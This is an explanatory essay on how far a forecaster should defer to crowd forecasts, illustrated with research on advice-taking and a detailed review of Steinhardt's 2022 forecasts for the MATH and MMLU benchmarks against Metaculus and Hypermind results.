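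A bigger problem for AI forecasts is the assumption that neither forecast is consistently too low. If a forecaster says 72%, the crowd says 74% and the score turns out to be 85%, no w between 0 and 1 would have helped much. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* suggests correcting the combined forecast by part of its last error. In the 1953 example, correcting for half of the previous month's error cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103. If the forecaster's last combined forecast was ten points too low, she would add five points to the next one. That correction seems too large when she has only one or two past benchmark results, but a smaller one is reasonable if both she and the crowd have been too low several times in a row.

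### Counting the trend line twice

The correlation between your errors and the crowd's often comes from a shared starting point. Suppose a benchmark's trend line points to 80%. Your analysis of the techniques, which is as reliable as the trend line, points to 70%, so you forecast 75%. The crowd starts from the same trend line, but its other evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 66%, so it forecasts 73%.

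Going halfway gives 74%, which is too high because it counts the trend line twice. There are only three pieces of evidence, 80, 70 and 66, and their average is 72. No w between 0 and 1 gives 72, because it is lower than both forecasts. You can get 72 by counting each forecast twice, because each combines two pieces of evidence, and then removing one copy of the trend line: (2 × 75 + 2 × 73 − 80)/3 = 72.

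Double counting damages the range more than the median. If each piece of evidence is typically off by 10 points, the halfway forecast is typically off by 6.1 points, only slightly more than the 5.8 points for the correct combination. But someone who thought the two forecasts were independent would expect to be off by only 5.0 points, and would make the range too narrow.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, study this problem in larger groups. One of their models has a common starting belief, a signal that everyone sees and a private signal for each person. A large crowd doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 people each average the 80% trend line with their own private evidence, which averages 66% across the group. The errors in the private evidence mostly cancel out, so 66% is a much better estimate than 80%. But the crowd's average forecast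 is still 73%, and adding another thousand people wouldn't change it.

Palley and Soll's solution, which they call pivoting, starts by asking each person to also guess the average of everyone else's forecasts. In this example the guesses would average 76.5%, because each person expects the others' private evidence to agree with their own forecast. The actual average forecast is 73%, which is 3.5 points lower. This shows that the private evidence points below the trend line, so the pooled forecast should move further down. The right move in this example is twice the gap, or seven points, which gives 66%.

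Someone looking at a published median lacks that second number and has to use judgment to allow for shared information. It helps to write down an independent estimate before looking at the crowd's. If you would have said 68% alone but wrote down 71% after glancing at the crowd's 74%, moving halfway to the crowd puts you at 72.5%, which is a w of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 you intended.

The next step is to list what the crowd probably already knows, such as the trend line, the comments and any announced models. If everything behind your forecast is on the list, you should move nearly all the way to the crowd's estimate. You should move less if you have evidence that the crowd lacks, such as a result that came out after most people had forecast.

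Forecasters can easily overrate such evidence. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, suggests asking what the experts would believe if you told them about it, then discounting the answer because people are too fond of their own arguments. A forecaster can test this by posting the evidence and seeing whether the crowd estimate moves.

### What people do with advice

In experiments, people usually move too little toward other people's estimates. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. He showed them their answers again, each beside an answer drawn at random from those of 50 other students, and let them revise. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The distance they moved divided by the distance to the advice, w, averaged 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged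 less than 0.5. Since the advice came from similar students, about 0.5 would have been right for a typical participant.

Yaniv's sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened. The student's first answer is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. Moving 27% of the way toward the adviser's answer gives 1885, while going halfway gives 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct answer, 1869. Averaging works well here because the two guesses are on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the decision researcher Jack Soll says that bracketing depends on people having different information and approaches. If both guesses are too early, the average cannot be closer to the truth than the better guess.

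How much accuracy people lose by moving too little depends on how they arrive at an average w of 0.27. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, moving halfway to the other's estimate every time cuts a person's typical miss by 29%, and moving 27% of the way every time cuts it by 22%. Someone who moves halfway on 54% of questions and ignores the advice on the rest also has an average w of 0.27, but she cuts her typical miss by only 15%. Many people seem to behave more like her. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) found that participants revising their own estimates often ignored advice, while those combining two other people's estimates averaged them, even though both groups got the same feedback about past accuracy.

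*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. It found that people discounted advice, and that advisers might lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv adds that the participants could tell good advice from bad but gave too little weight to both. He thinks this is because people can remember the reasons for their own answer but can't see the adviser's. This would also explain why the students who knew more discounted advice more heavily.

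Yaniv's students also gave less weight to advice that was far from their own answers. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* found the same pattern when people saw two, four or eight opinions. Ignoring a whole group loses more accuracy than ignoring one adviser. If eight advisers are each as accurate as you are, and their errors are no more similar to each other's than to yours, the best weight for your own answer is only one-ninth.

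*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. It accepts Jack Soll and Richard Larrick's 2009 finding that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that trusting people too much can do serious harm outside the laboratory. That is a good reason to discount a salesman's advice but a weaker one to discount a Metaculus median, because the forecasters behind it are trying to be accurate and mostly gain nothing from misleading you.

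Another experiment complicates the advice to write down an independent impression first. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people estimate the calories in various foods using other people's opinions. Those who could not form their own opinion beforehand did better than those who could, because they had no opinion of their own to give too much weight. An independent impression is still worth having, since it is the only thing you can add to what the crowd knows. One way to avoid overweighting it is to choose w before looking at the crowd's forecast and stick to it.

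### Arguments for and against deference

Philosophers also disagree about how much your own opinion should count. Lewis argues that it should count no more than the opinion of any other person who is equally likely to be right. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at judging trees and have heard each other's arguments. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would do better this way than by favouring either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the fact that an opinion is your own is no extra reason to trust it.

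The weight formula gives the same answer under Lewis's assumptions. If you are one of 101 equally accurate forecasters and everyone's errors are equally correlated, your forecast should get a weight of 1/101, whatever the correlation is. But if the other 100 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and only 0.3 with yours, your weight rises from 1% to 23%, even though you are no more accurate than they are. Giving yourself the same weight as everyone else is therefore right only if you reason much as the others do.

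Lewis goes further when the others are experts. He compares the layperson to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, and says that the sundial adds practically nothing. This also fits the formula, which gives you a weight of 1.5% if you typically miss by 8 points, the experts typically miss by 1, and your errors are unrelated to theirs. But crowds that forecast AI benchmarks are not that accurate, as the 2022 MATH result showed, so the case for deferring almost fully to them has to rest mainly on shared information.

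Critics of modesty such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky think that experts sometimes fail badly and that a careful outsider can tell when. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis replies that both claims have to be true before anyone should bet against the experts. He thinks that even good contrarians are wrong more often than right, so their views should lower your confidence in the consensus without replacing it. He does credit the community around Yudkowsky with one big success, on AI.

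That exception matters here because AI forecasters have repeatedly erred in the same direction. It supports a lower w for someone whose past forecasts were less wrong than the crowd's. Knowing that the crowd was too low isn't enough, since her own forecasts may have been too low as well. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?", and past forecasts are the best way to answer.

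Other philosophers object to averaging itself. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and learns that an equally good colleague independently reached 96%. She should become surer, because two doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake, but averaging would make her slightly less sure. Their rule instead multiplies the doctors' odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, which makes her more than 99.8% sure.

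Easwaran and colleagues multiply the odds from the two forecasts, then divide by the odds that the shared information supports, to avoid counting that information twice. Suppose the trend line alone gives an 80% chance that a score will pass some threshold, and you and the crowd both say 90%. Your forecast and the crowd's each give odds of 9 to 1, and the trend line gives 4 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 × 9/4, or about 20 to 1, which is 95%. Without the correction, the result would be nearly 99%. If you and the crowd had both said 80%, the corrected result would also be 80%, because neither of you added anything to the trend line.

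The shift formula cannot produce that 95%, since a weighted average of 90% and 90% is always 90%. But Easwaran and colleagues' rule needs an estimate of what the shared information supports, which is harder to get than a crowd median. Full deference is a special case of their rule. If the other person knows everything you know and more, your odds are the shared odds, so they cancel out and the rule gives the other person's forecast.

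Another worry is that modesty defeats itself, since many philosophers reject it and a modest person should defer to them. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) argues that someone can rationally remain modest while doubting that modesty is rational. Forecasters can mostly avoid this puzzle by scoring their forecasts with and without the shift toward the crowd and keeping whichever version scores better.

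Deference can also make a crowd estimate worse, even when it improves each member's forecast. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, studied Estimize, a site where people forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information put less weight on what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it contained less of that private knowledge.

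In Lewis's example, Adam's own view is 80% and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice first moves halfway to Adam and reports 60%, the average of the three reports rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times.

A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. Individuals did best when the average made up about 78% of each guess. The crowd learned too slowly if people deferred more than that. If they deferred less, any one person could do better by copying the average, so people had an incentive to free-ride on others' observations. The simulation is unpublished and the 78% figure depends on its assumptions, but any site that shows the crowd's forecast could plausibly create the same incentive.

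Lewis suggests keeping two numbers, an independent impression, which he calls the credence "by my lights", and an all-things-considered view, which takes into account what other people think. He recommends acting on the all-things-considered view but publishing the independent impression, since other people can combine it with their own without double counting. Claire Zabel, in reply, prefers publishing both, because readers often can't tell which one they are getting. Publishing both seems right for Metaculus, where the scoring rewards people for submitting their all-things-considered view and they can post their independent impression in the comments.

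## Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU, adjusted toward Metaculus

On 17 July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, forecast the best scores that AI would reach on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks by 30 June 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. His post, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, gives his reasons, his own percentiles, and the percentiles he settled on after looking at Metaculus. Few forecasters write down all three, which makes it possible here to work out how much weight Steinhardt gave the Metaculus forecasts.

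Steinhardt had reason to be careful. In 2021 he had paid forecasters at Hypermind to predict the same benchmarks, and they expected a MATH record of 12.7% by June 2022. He thought at the time that the Hypermind forecasts were too high, as he recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), but the record turned out to be 50.3%.

For 2023 he spent an hour on the forecasts with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and revised. His own forecast therefore already drew on several people's ideas, although he combined them himself at the end.

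### Five angles on MATH

The record of 50.3% belonged to Minerva, a Google language model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built it by further training an existing model, PaLM, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). Minerva writes out its working. Attempting each problem 64 times and giving the most common answer raised its score from 33.6% to 50.3%. This majority vote helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers rarely match.

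Steinhardt's inside view was a list of things that someone could still improve:

- A better way of choosing among the attempts could easily add 8 points and might add 25. With 256 attempts per problem, a smaller version of Minerva reached the right answer by correct reasoning at least once on 68% of problems or more, but majority vote picked the right answer on only 43%.
- Training on more mathematical text might add about 5 points.
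- A better-trained version of PaLM might add 4.
- Better step-by-step reasoning could add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10.
- A larger model might add a couple.

The estimated gain of 4 points from a better-trained PaLM shows how rough these estimates were. Google had trained PaLM on too little text for its size, and Steinhardt judged that a properly trained model would do about as well as one four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 4 is about 64% of a factor of 8.7, which gives about 4.5 points.

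The items on the list add up to about 23 points, but Steinhardt didn't expect all of them to happen. Assuming that Google or another large organization tried to improve the score, his 25th percentile was a gain of 14 points, his median 21 and his 80th percentile 28. Those gains would bring the score to about 64%, 71% and 78%.

His second approach was to extend the straight line through the last two records, which rose by about 2.9 points a month. Twelve months at that pace would add 34.8 points and give 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden jump, so he guessed that MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which adds 20.9 points and gives 71%.

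Two results are a weak basis for a trend. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, notes that the best published score was still about 7% until the Minerva paper came out a day before the 2022 deadline. A trend line drawn the same way two days before the deadline would have been flat.

Steinhardt's third approach used how often researchers publish relevant papers. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. He guessed that 1.1 major papers on mathematics appeared each year. If papers appear independently at a steady rate r, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in a year is e^−r. That gives an 18% chance of no new record-setting language model and a 33% chance of no major mathematics paper.

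If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or about 6%. If a year without language model papers always meant a year without mathematics papers too, the chance would be 18%. Steinhardt thought the two were positively correlated, and that a new language model might come out without anyone trying Minerva's methods on MATH. He put the chance of no real progress, meaning a gain of 5 points or less, at 12%, which is halfway between 6% and 18%.

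Fourth, he looked at Minerva's errors. The group estimated that about 30% of them were calculation mistakes. Minerva got 49.7% of the problems wrong, so fixing these mistakes would add about 15 points and raise its accuracy to 65%. He also guessed that the full-size Minerva produced a correct solution at least once on about 80% of problems, so always selecting the correct solution when there was one would add 30 points. This overlaps heavily with the first item on his list of improvements, so it is hardly separate evidence.

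Finally, he noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps go higher, but he did not say by how much. Mechanically adding half of the previous year's miss, the correction that worked well on the 1953 forecasts, would have raised his median by 19 points to 90%, which was much too high.

### His combination and an explicit one

Steinhardt combined all this by intuition. The first column of numbers below shows his resulting forecast, and the second shows that forecast after he moved it toward Metaculus. The third shows the result of applying the pooling rules to his first three angles, without adjusting for past underestimates or the crowd.

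| Percentile | His own combination | After moving toward Metaculus | Explicit pooling of his angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | about 54% | 55% | 54% |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Median | 71% | 73% | 69.5% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% | 82% |

(His own list started at the 12th percentile, which he put at 55%.)

The list of improvements gives a distribution centred on 71% with a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points. The slowed trend is also centred on 71%, and Steinhardt called 85% "probably" a ceiling. If 85% is the 95th percentile, the standard deviation is about 8.5 points. Because the two distributions are so similar, the linear pool, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool all give roughly a bell curve centred on 71% with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

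Multiplying the two forecasts as if they were independent would shrink the standard deviation too far, to a little over 6. Steinhardt chose 60% of the earlier pace, rather than a lower figure, because he could still see many easy improvements. The trend forecast therefore already relied on the list of improvements, so the two forecasts' agreement on 71% is weaker evidence than it seems.

The second step adds the chance of no progress. Steinhardt estimated the improvements assuming that somebody would try, so the forecast should be a mixture, with 12% of the probability between 50% and 55% and the other 88% on the bell curve. This lowers the median from 71% to 69.5%, or by less if the trend already includes some stagnation.

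Steinhardt's own median was 71%, so he either ignored the 12% chance at the median or offset it by allowing for his past underestimates. The difference is larger at the top, where the explicit version gives about a 5% chance of a score above 85% and his combination gives about 14%, even though he had called 85% a probable ceiling. The higher estimate seems wise, because his field had just been wrong by almost 38 points and a formula that pools only the listed angles can't allow for improvements that nobody listed.

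### The implied weight on the crowd

Steinhardt wrote that he would "adjust up slightly" toward the Metaculus median of 74%. Under the shift formula, his move from 71% to 73% implies a weight on the crowd of

w = (73 − 71)/(74 − 71) = 2/3.

Two-thirds of the way is a large move, but it looked slight because the gap was only three points.

At the 75th percentile the weight was higher. Steinhardt didn't state that percentile, but linear interpolation between the ones he did state gives 78.5% before the move and 82.2% after it. The crowd's figure was 83%, so w was 3.7/4.5, or about 0.8. The other percentiles also shifted unevenly, by three points at the 33rd, four at the 80th and one at the 90th. He seems to have redrawn the curve by eye to look more like the crowd's. The post doesn't give the crowd's other percentiles, so we can't confirm that any single w reproduces the new curve.

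These weights are imprecise. If he rounded his medians to whole numbers, the true w at the median could be from 0.4 to about 0.85.

A two-thirds weight on Metaculus is about right for a forecaster who typically misses by 8 points and a crowd that misses by 6, if their errors are at most weakly correlated. The correlation was probably higher, because Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters had read the same Minerva paper and knew about the same failed forecasts from 2021. A higher correlation would justify putting even more weight on Metaculus.

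But it also means that he may have corrected for past underestimates twice. His 71% may already have included such a correction, and the crowd's 74% probably did too, given the reminder of the 2022 miss on the question page. If so, moving toward the crowd added the same correction again.

Moving the explicit version toward the crowd gives a slightly lower forecast than Steinhardt's, which had a median of 73%. The figures below assume the crowd's forecast was a bell curve that fits its median and 75th percentile. With equal weights, all three pooling rules give a median between 71% and 72% and a 75th percentile of 79% or 80%. With two-thirds of the weight on the crowd, quantile averaging gives a median of 72.5% and a 75th percentile of about 81%. How far to slow the trend and how much room to leave at the top mattered more than this adjustment.

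### The MATH result

Metaculus' question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved at 69.6%. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's final forecast and at about the 47th percentile of his own combined forecast before he adjusted it toward Metaculus. The adjustment made his median less accurate, moving it from 1.4 to 3.4 points too high.

Whether the shift made the whole forecast worse depends on the scoring rule. With probability spread evenly between his stated percentiles, his own combination had a density of 2.1% per point at 69.6, for a log score of 0.75, and the shifted forecast had 2.4%, for a log score of 0.89. The shift slightly improved the log score only because it narrowed the gap between the 33rd percentile and the median, and a smoother curve would remove most of the difference.

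Another way to score a distribution is to add up the Brier scores for every possible threshold (whether the record will be at or below 60%, 61% and so on). Lower is better, and probability placed close to the result improves the score. Steinhardt's own combination scores 3.3 and the version shifted toward Metaculus scores 3.7, so on this measure the shift made the forecast slightly worse.

Neither difference is strong evidence about whether moving toward the crowd is a good method. Steinhardt's final forecast gave a 48% chance of a score below 72%, in which case his old median would be closer than his new one. So even if the final forecast's probabilities were exactly right, the shift would look like a mistake almost half the time. If a two-point shift does put the median in the best place, and scores typically land 13 points from it, it would take about 700 separate questions to clearly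 distinguish the average improvement in squared error from noise.

The outcome also depended on a single paper. In April 2023, *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2023) reported a new record of 53.9%. The score had risen by only 3.6 points in almost ten months, and no real progress, which Steinhardt had given a 12% chance, looked like the likely outcome. Then, on 31 May, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported the 69.6%. If that paper had appeared five weeks later, the result would have been below the 10th percentile of both his forecasts.

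The same paper contains a better score, 78.2%, which didn't count. Lightman and his colleagues got it with a second model that checked solutions, and they had trained that model partly on 4,500 problems from the MATH test set. The question's rules excluded any system trained on test problems. If the 78.2% had counted, the shift would have brought Steinhardt's median two points closer to the truth. (He was also the judge of any ambiguous cases, which he called "a bit sketchy", but the rule on test problems was clear enough.)

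Even the 69.6% is uncertain. Lightman and colleagues had already used most of the test problems, so they measured their scores on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. A score of about 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, which is as much as Steinhardt moved his median.

### MMLU and a possible double count

MMLU had a smoother history, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. DeepMind's Chinchilla had set the record of 67.5% in March 2022. Among models given only a few example questions, the best score had been 43.9% in July 2020 and 60.0% in December 2021. Scores therefore rose 0.9 points a month over the first 17 months and 2.5 points a month over the next three. He chose 1.2, which is also the average over the whole period. He expected 75% of that pace in the coming year, or 0.9 points a month, for a total gain of 10.8 points. This was a smaller slowdown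 than he expected for MATH because MMLU was already past its first big jump.

He also noticed that the two best models had different strengths. Minerva scored 75.0% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those are 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a model as good as Minerva on them and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would score (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall, or 74.2%. He thought there was a 65% chance that someone would build such a model.

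Adding 5 points to this estimate for other easy improvements gave him 79.2%, while adding the trend's 10.8 points instead gave 85%. He leaned toward a median of 83%, then lowered it to 82% because of the 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear. His final forecast had an 18th percentile of 74%, a 25th of 77% and a 75th of 89%.

The reasoning behind the 85% forecast may count the same gain twice. If somebody trains a model with both strengths during the year, the resulting gain is already part of the year's trend. Earlier gains on MMLU came about in the same way, as each lab built on what the others had published. A forecaster would count the gain once by starting from the last actual record, 67.5% in March 2022, and adding 0.9 points a month for fifteen months, which gives 81%.

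In Steinhardt's defence, Minerva already existed in June 2022, so the field could do better than the MMLU record showed. But the trend of 1.2 points a month would account for 3.6 of the 6.7 points of progress between March and the end of June, so only 3.1 points were ahead of schedule. He therefore double-counted three or four points, and his preference for 83% over 85% removed about half of that.

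The result was 86.4%, which OpenAI's GPT-4 reached in March 2023. This was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, with a log score of about 1.3. The old trend, with no slowdown, would have given 85.5% by June. His main mistake was therefore to assume a slowdown, which lowered his forecast by 3.6 points. The double count had raised it by about as much, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Removing only the double count would have made the forecast more logical but less accurate.

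Steinhardt did not move his MMLU forecast toward the Metaculus median because the two were already close. A commenter on the post gives the median as 83%, so moving two-thirds of the way would have added less than a point. Both his forecast and the median were too low. Adding about five points, half of the previous year's miss on MMLU, would have raised his forecast to 87%, but the same correction would have made his MATH forecast much worse.

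Steinhardt's choice of Metaculus over Hypermind mattered more than how much weight he gave it. Hypermind's median for MATH was 64.1%, and he called the gap interesting but didn't adjust for it. If he had averaged the two crowds' medians and moved two-thirds of the way to that average, his MATH median would have been 69.7%, which was almost exactly right. On MMLU, where Hypermind's median was 72.5%, the same procedure would have lowered his forecast to about 79%, more than seven points too low. He had a good argument against Hypermind's MMLU median, which was lower than what two existing models could achieve together, but he gave no such argument on MATH.

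### Which reasons proved right

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning from a year earlier. For MATH, he estimated how much each change had contributed to the new record. The table compares these estimates with what he had expected.

| Source of improvement | Expected gain, in points | Estimated actual gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
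| More mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better-trained base model | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |
| Total | 21 (his median) | 18 |

The totals are close partly by luck. The item he had ranked first contributed nothing to the score that counted, but larger gains elsewhere made up for it. His estimates account for all but a little over a point of the actual 19.3-point gain.

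The 8 points for better reasoning are the most speculative figure in the table. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained the model on them for one pass. They wanted only to teach it to write one step per line. Steinhardt suspects that this also made it better at mathematics, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on an easier benchmark from 74% to 82%. His explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published few details of how it built GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could check the table's breakdown.

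Steinhardt wrongly assumed that the next model to set the record would have at least as much mathematical text as Minerva, which had trained on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of it. Lightman and his colleagues used a collection of only 1.5 billion tokens, though they filtered it more strictly. Steinhardt concluded that he should allow for a new model being worse in one respect even if it is better in most. He had also forgotten that larger models usually get more training data of every kind.

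Steinhardt counts better selection among attempts as the one major improvement that didn't happen, though he notes that the paper did include it. In his original post, he was doubtful about one method of selection, which uses a verifier, a model trained to check solutions. A verifier had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on the easier benchmark, but he doubted that anyone would easily build a good one for problems as varied as MATH's, or even seriously try within the year. Lightman and his colleagues built a good one by collecting 800,000 human labels that marked individual solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and training a model to estimate the chance that each step was correct. Multiplying those chances gave each solution a score, and picking the highest-scoring solution beat majority vote by 8.6 points. This gain was within the range he had given for better selection, so his list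 was more accurate than the table suggests, although his doubts about verifiers didn't hold up as well.

Steinhardt had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from general improvements to language models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions, with no special training for the exam. He thinks he slightly underestimated the effect of scale. The better prompting he had predicted already existed and others had used it on different benchmarks, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU score with it by the deadline. He had given a 20% chance to systems that look up facts during the exam, but GPT-4 didn't do that.

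Overall, Steinhardt judged his reasoning on MATH "good but not great" and his reasoning on MMLU fairly good, and he warned that two questions are a small sample. That seems fair, but his review leaves out the shift toward Metaculus. He scores his final percentiles and ranks them slightly behind the crowd's, but doesn't examine how his own combination would have done.

### The two benchmarks since then

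MATH and MMLU no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users about the record at the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. For MMLU, the directory There's An AI For That lists a top score of 90.2%, just above the 89.8% that Cotra gives as expert level, and calls the benchmark largely saturated.

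When Steinhardt wrote his post, Metaculus's median forecasts for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. He found the MMLU figure more surprising, but models exceeded only the MATH forecast, and did so six months early.

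## How accurate Metaculus and Hypermind were on AI benchmarks

In 2022, Steinhardt moved his forecasts toward Metaculus's and left out Hypermind's. He had some reason to leave out Hypermind, given its record. In August 2021, its forecasters had predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. Two of these tested vision. Something Something v2 involves recognizing actions in short videos, and a hard version of CIFAR-10 involves labeling pictures that have been altered slightly to fool the system.

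| Benchmark | Hypermind's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% intervals, but progress on altered pictures was slower than the crowd expected. The MATH error depended on timing, because the crowd's forecast of 12.7% looked too high until the Minerva paper came out.

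Hypermind's forecasters had little reason to try hard. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four yearly questions and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. The site also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, also did badly with better pay and no such limit. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

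Eli Lifland, who forecast on Hypermind, later thought that its limit on the shape of forecasts had probably made little difference on MATH. He was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have chosen any shape. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result.

### The 2023 questions

Metaculus had no matching questions for June 2022, so we can't tell from that year's misses which crowd was more accurate. The first direct comparison uses median forecasts made in July 2022 for June 2023.

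| Benchmark | Hypermind | Metaculus | Steinhardt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 83% | 82% | 86.4% |

Metaculus missed by 4.4 points on MATH and 3.4 on MMLU, while Hypermind missed by 5.5 on MATH and 13.9 on MMLU. Nearly all of the difference between the two platforms comes from MMLU. Even so, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's full distribution was better on MATH, because it was narrower and still included the result.

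The typical error over the two questions was 3.9 points for Metaculus and 10.6 for Hypermind. This gap could be due to chance. If the two crowds were equally accurate and all these errors were unrelated, a gap this large in Metaculus's favor would occur about one time in eight.

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked all the groups he could compare and put Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself. On medians alone the two tied, since each missed by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 4.4 on the other. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 forecasting exercise, ranked third. That tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, ranked fourth, and Hypermind came last.

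The middle of this ranking is less certain than the top and bottom. The tournament's forecasts were for 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt judged them partly by comparing them with Metaculus's latest forecast for that year, even though Metaculus was also being ranked. Later results supported his order for the tournament's two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given the actual MATH and MMLU outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters had.

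Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking how accurate each type of forecaster is on questions six to 24 months ahead, and using the results to weight longer-range forecasts. That is a good idea, but two questions are too few to set weights reliably. If we take the typical misses of 3.9 points for Metaculus and 10.6 for Hypermind at face value, Hypermind would get 12% of the weight in a pool of the two if their errors were unrelated, and none if the correlation between their errors were above 0.37. A correlation that high is likely because both crowds could read the same papers, so leaving Hypermind out was reasonable.

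### Why Hypermind was so low on MMLU

One participant, who had also forecast in the tournament, thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than other groups. The participant recalled that the site plotted current scores next to the questions, which may have anchored people who knew little else. The participant also wondered whether some of the 2023 forecasts were left over from 2021.

The most plausible of these explanations seems to be that Hypermind's forecasts were stale. Hypermind had been collecting forecasts for 2023 since August 2021, whereas Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022. Everyone who answered it could already see the 67.5% result and how badly the earlier forecasts had done. If staleness was the main problem, Metaculus did better largely because its question was newer, and a forecaster choosing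 between two crowds has reason to check the dates of the forecasts as well as the platform.

Outdated forecasts can't fully explain the miss, because forecasters had time to update. In July, Steinhardt publicly explained why he thought Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% was too low. The Hypermind forecasts he later scored didn't close until 14 August, yet the result was still far outside their range.

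The participant who offered these explanations had abstained from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. Crowds often lack the best-informed people because employees and outside testers usually must keep results secret.

### Metaculus's forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022, Metaculus users also forecast the two benchmarks for later years.

| Benchmark | Deadline | Median in July 2022 | Best score |
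|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2024 | 83% | probably 91.1% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU | June 2024 | 88% | about 90% |
| MMLU | June 2025 | 93% | over 90% |

The 91.1% is the figure Metaculus displayed beside the MATH question in early 2025, apparently as the 2024 result. The 94.8% record at the start of 2025 comes from the question Barnett wrote. On MMLU, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes a 2025 paper that puts frontier models above 90%. Metaculus had not resolved either of the June 2025 questions several months after the deadline.

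The MATH forecasts for these years were clearly too low. The median for 2025 implied a 12% error rate for the best system, but the actual rate was about 5%. The MMLU forecasts were within a few points. These are good forecasts for two or three years ahead, especially compared with Hypermind's from 2021.

The final forecasts on Metaculus's question pages look far more accurate, but they are weak evidence of skill. For *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), which asked about a set of graduate-level science questions, the closing median was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. For MMLU in June 2023, the last median Metaculus shows is 86.6% and the result was 86.4%. OpenAI had published GPT-4's score more than three months before that deadline, so forecasters only had to guess whether anyone would beat it.

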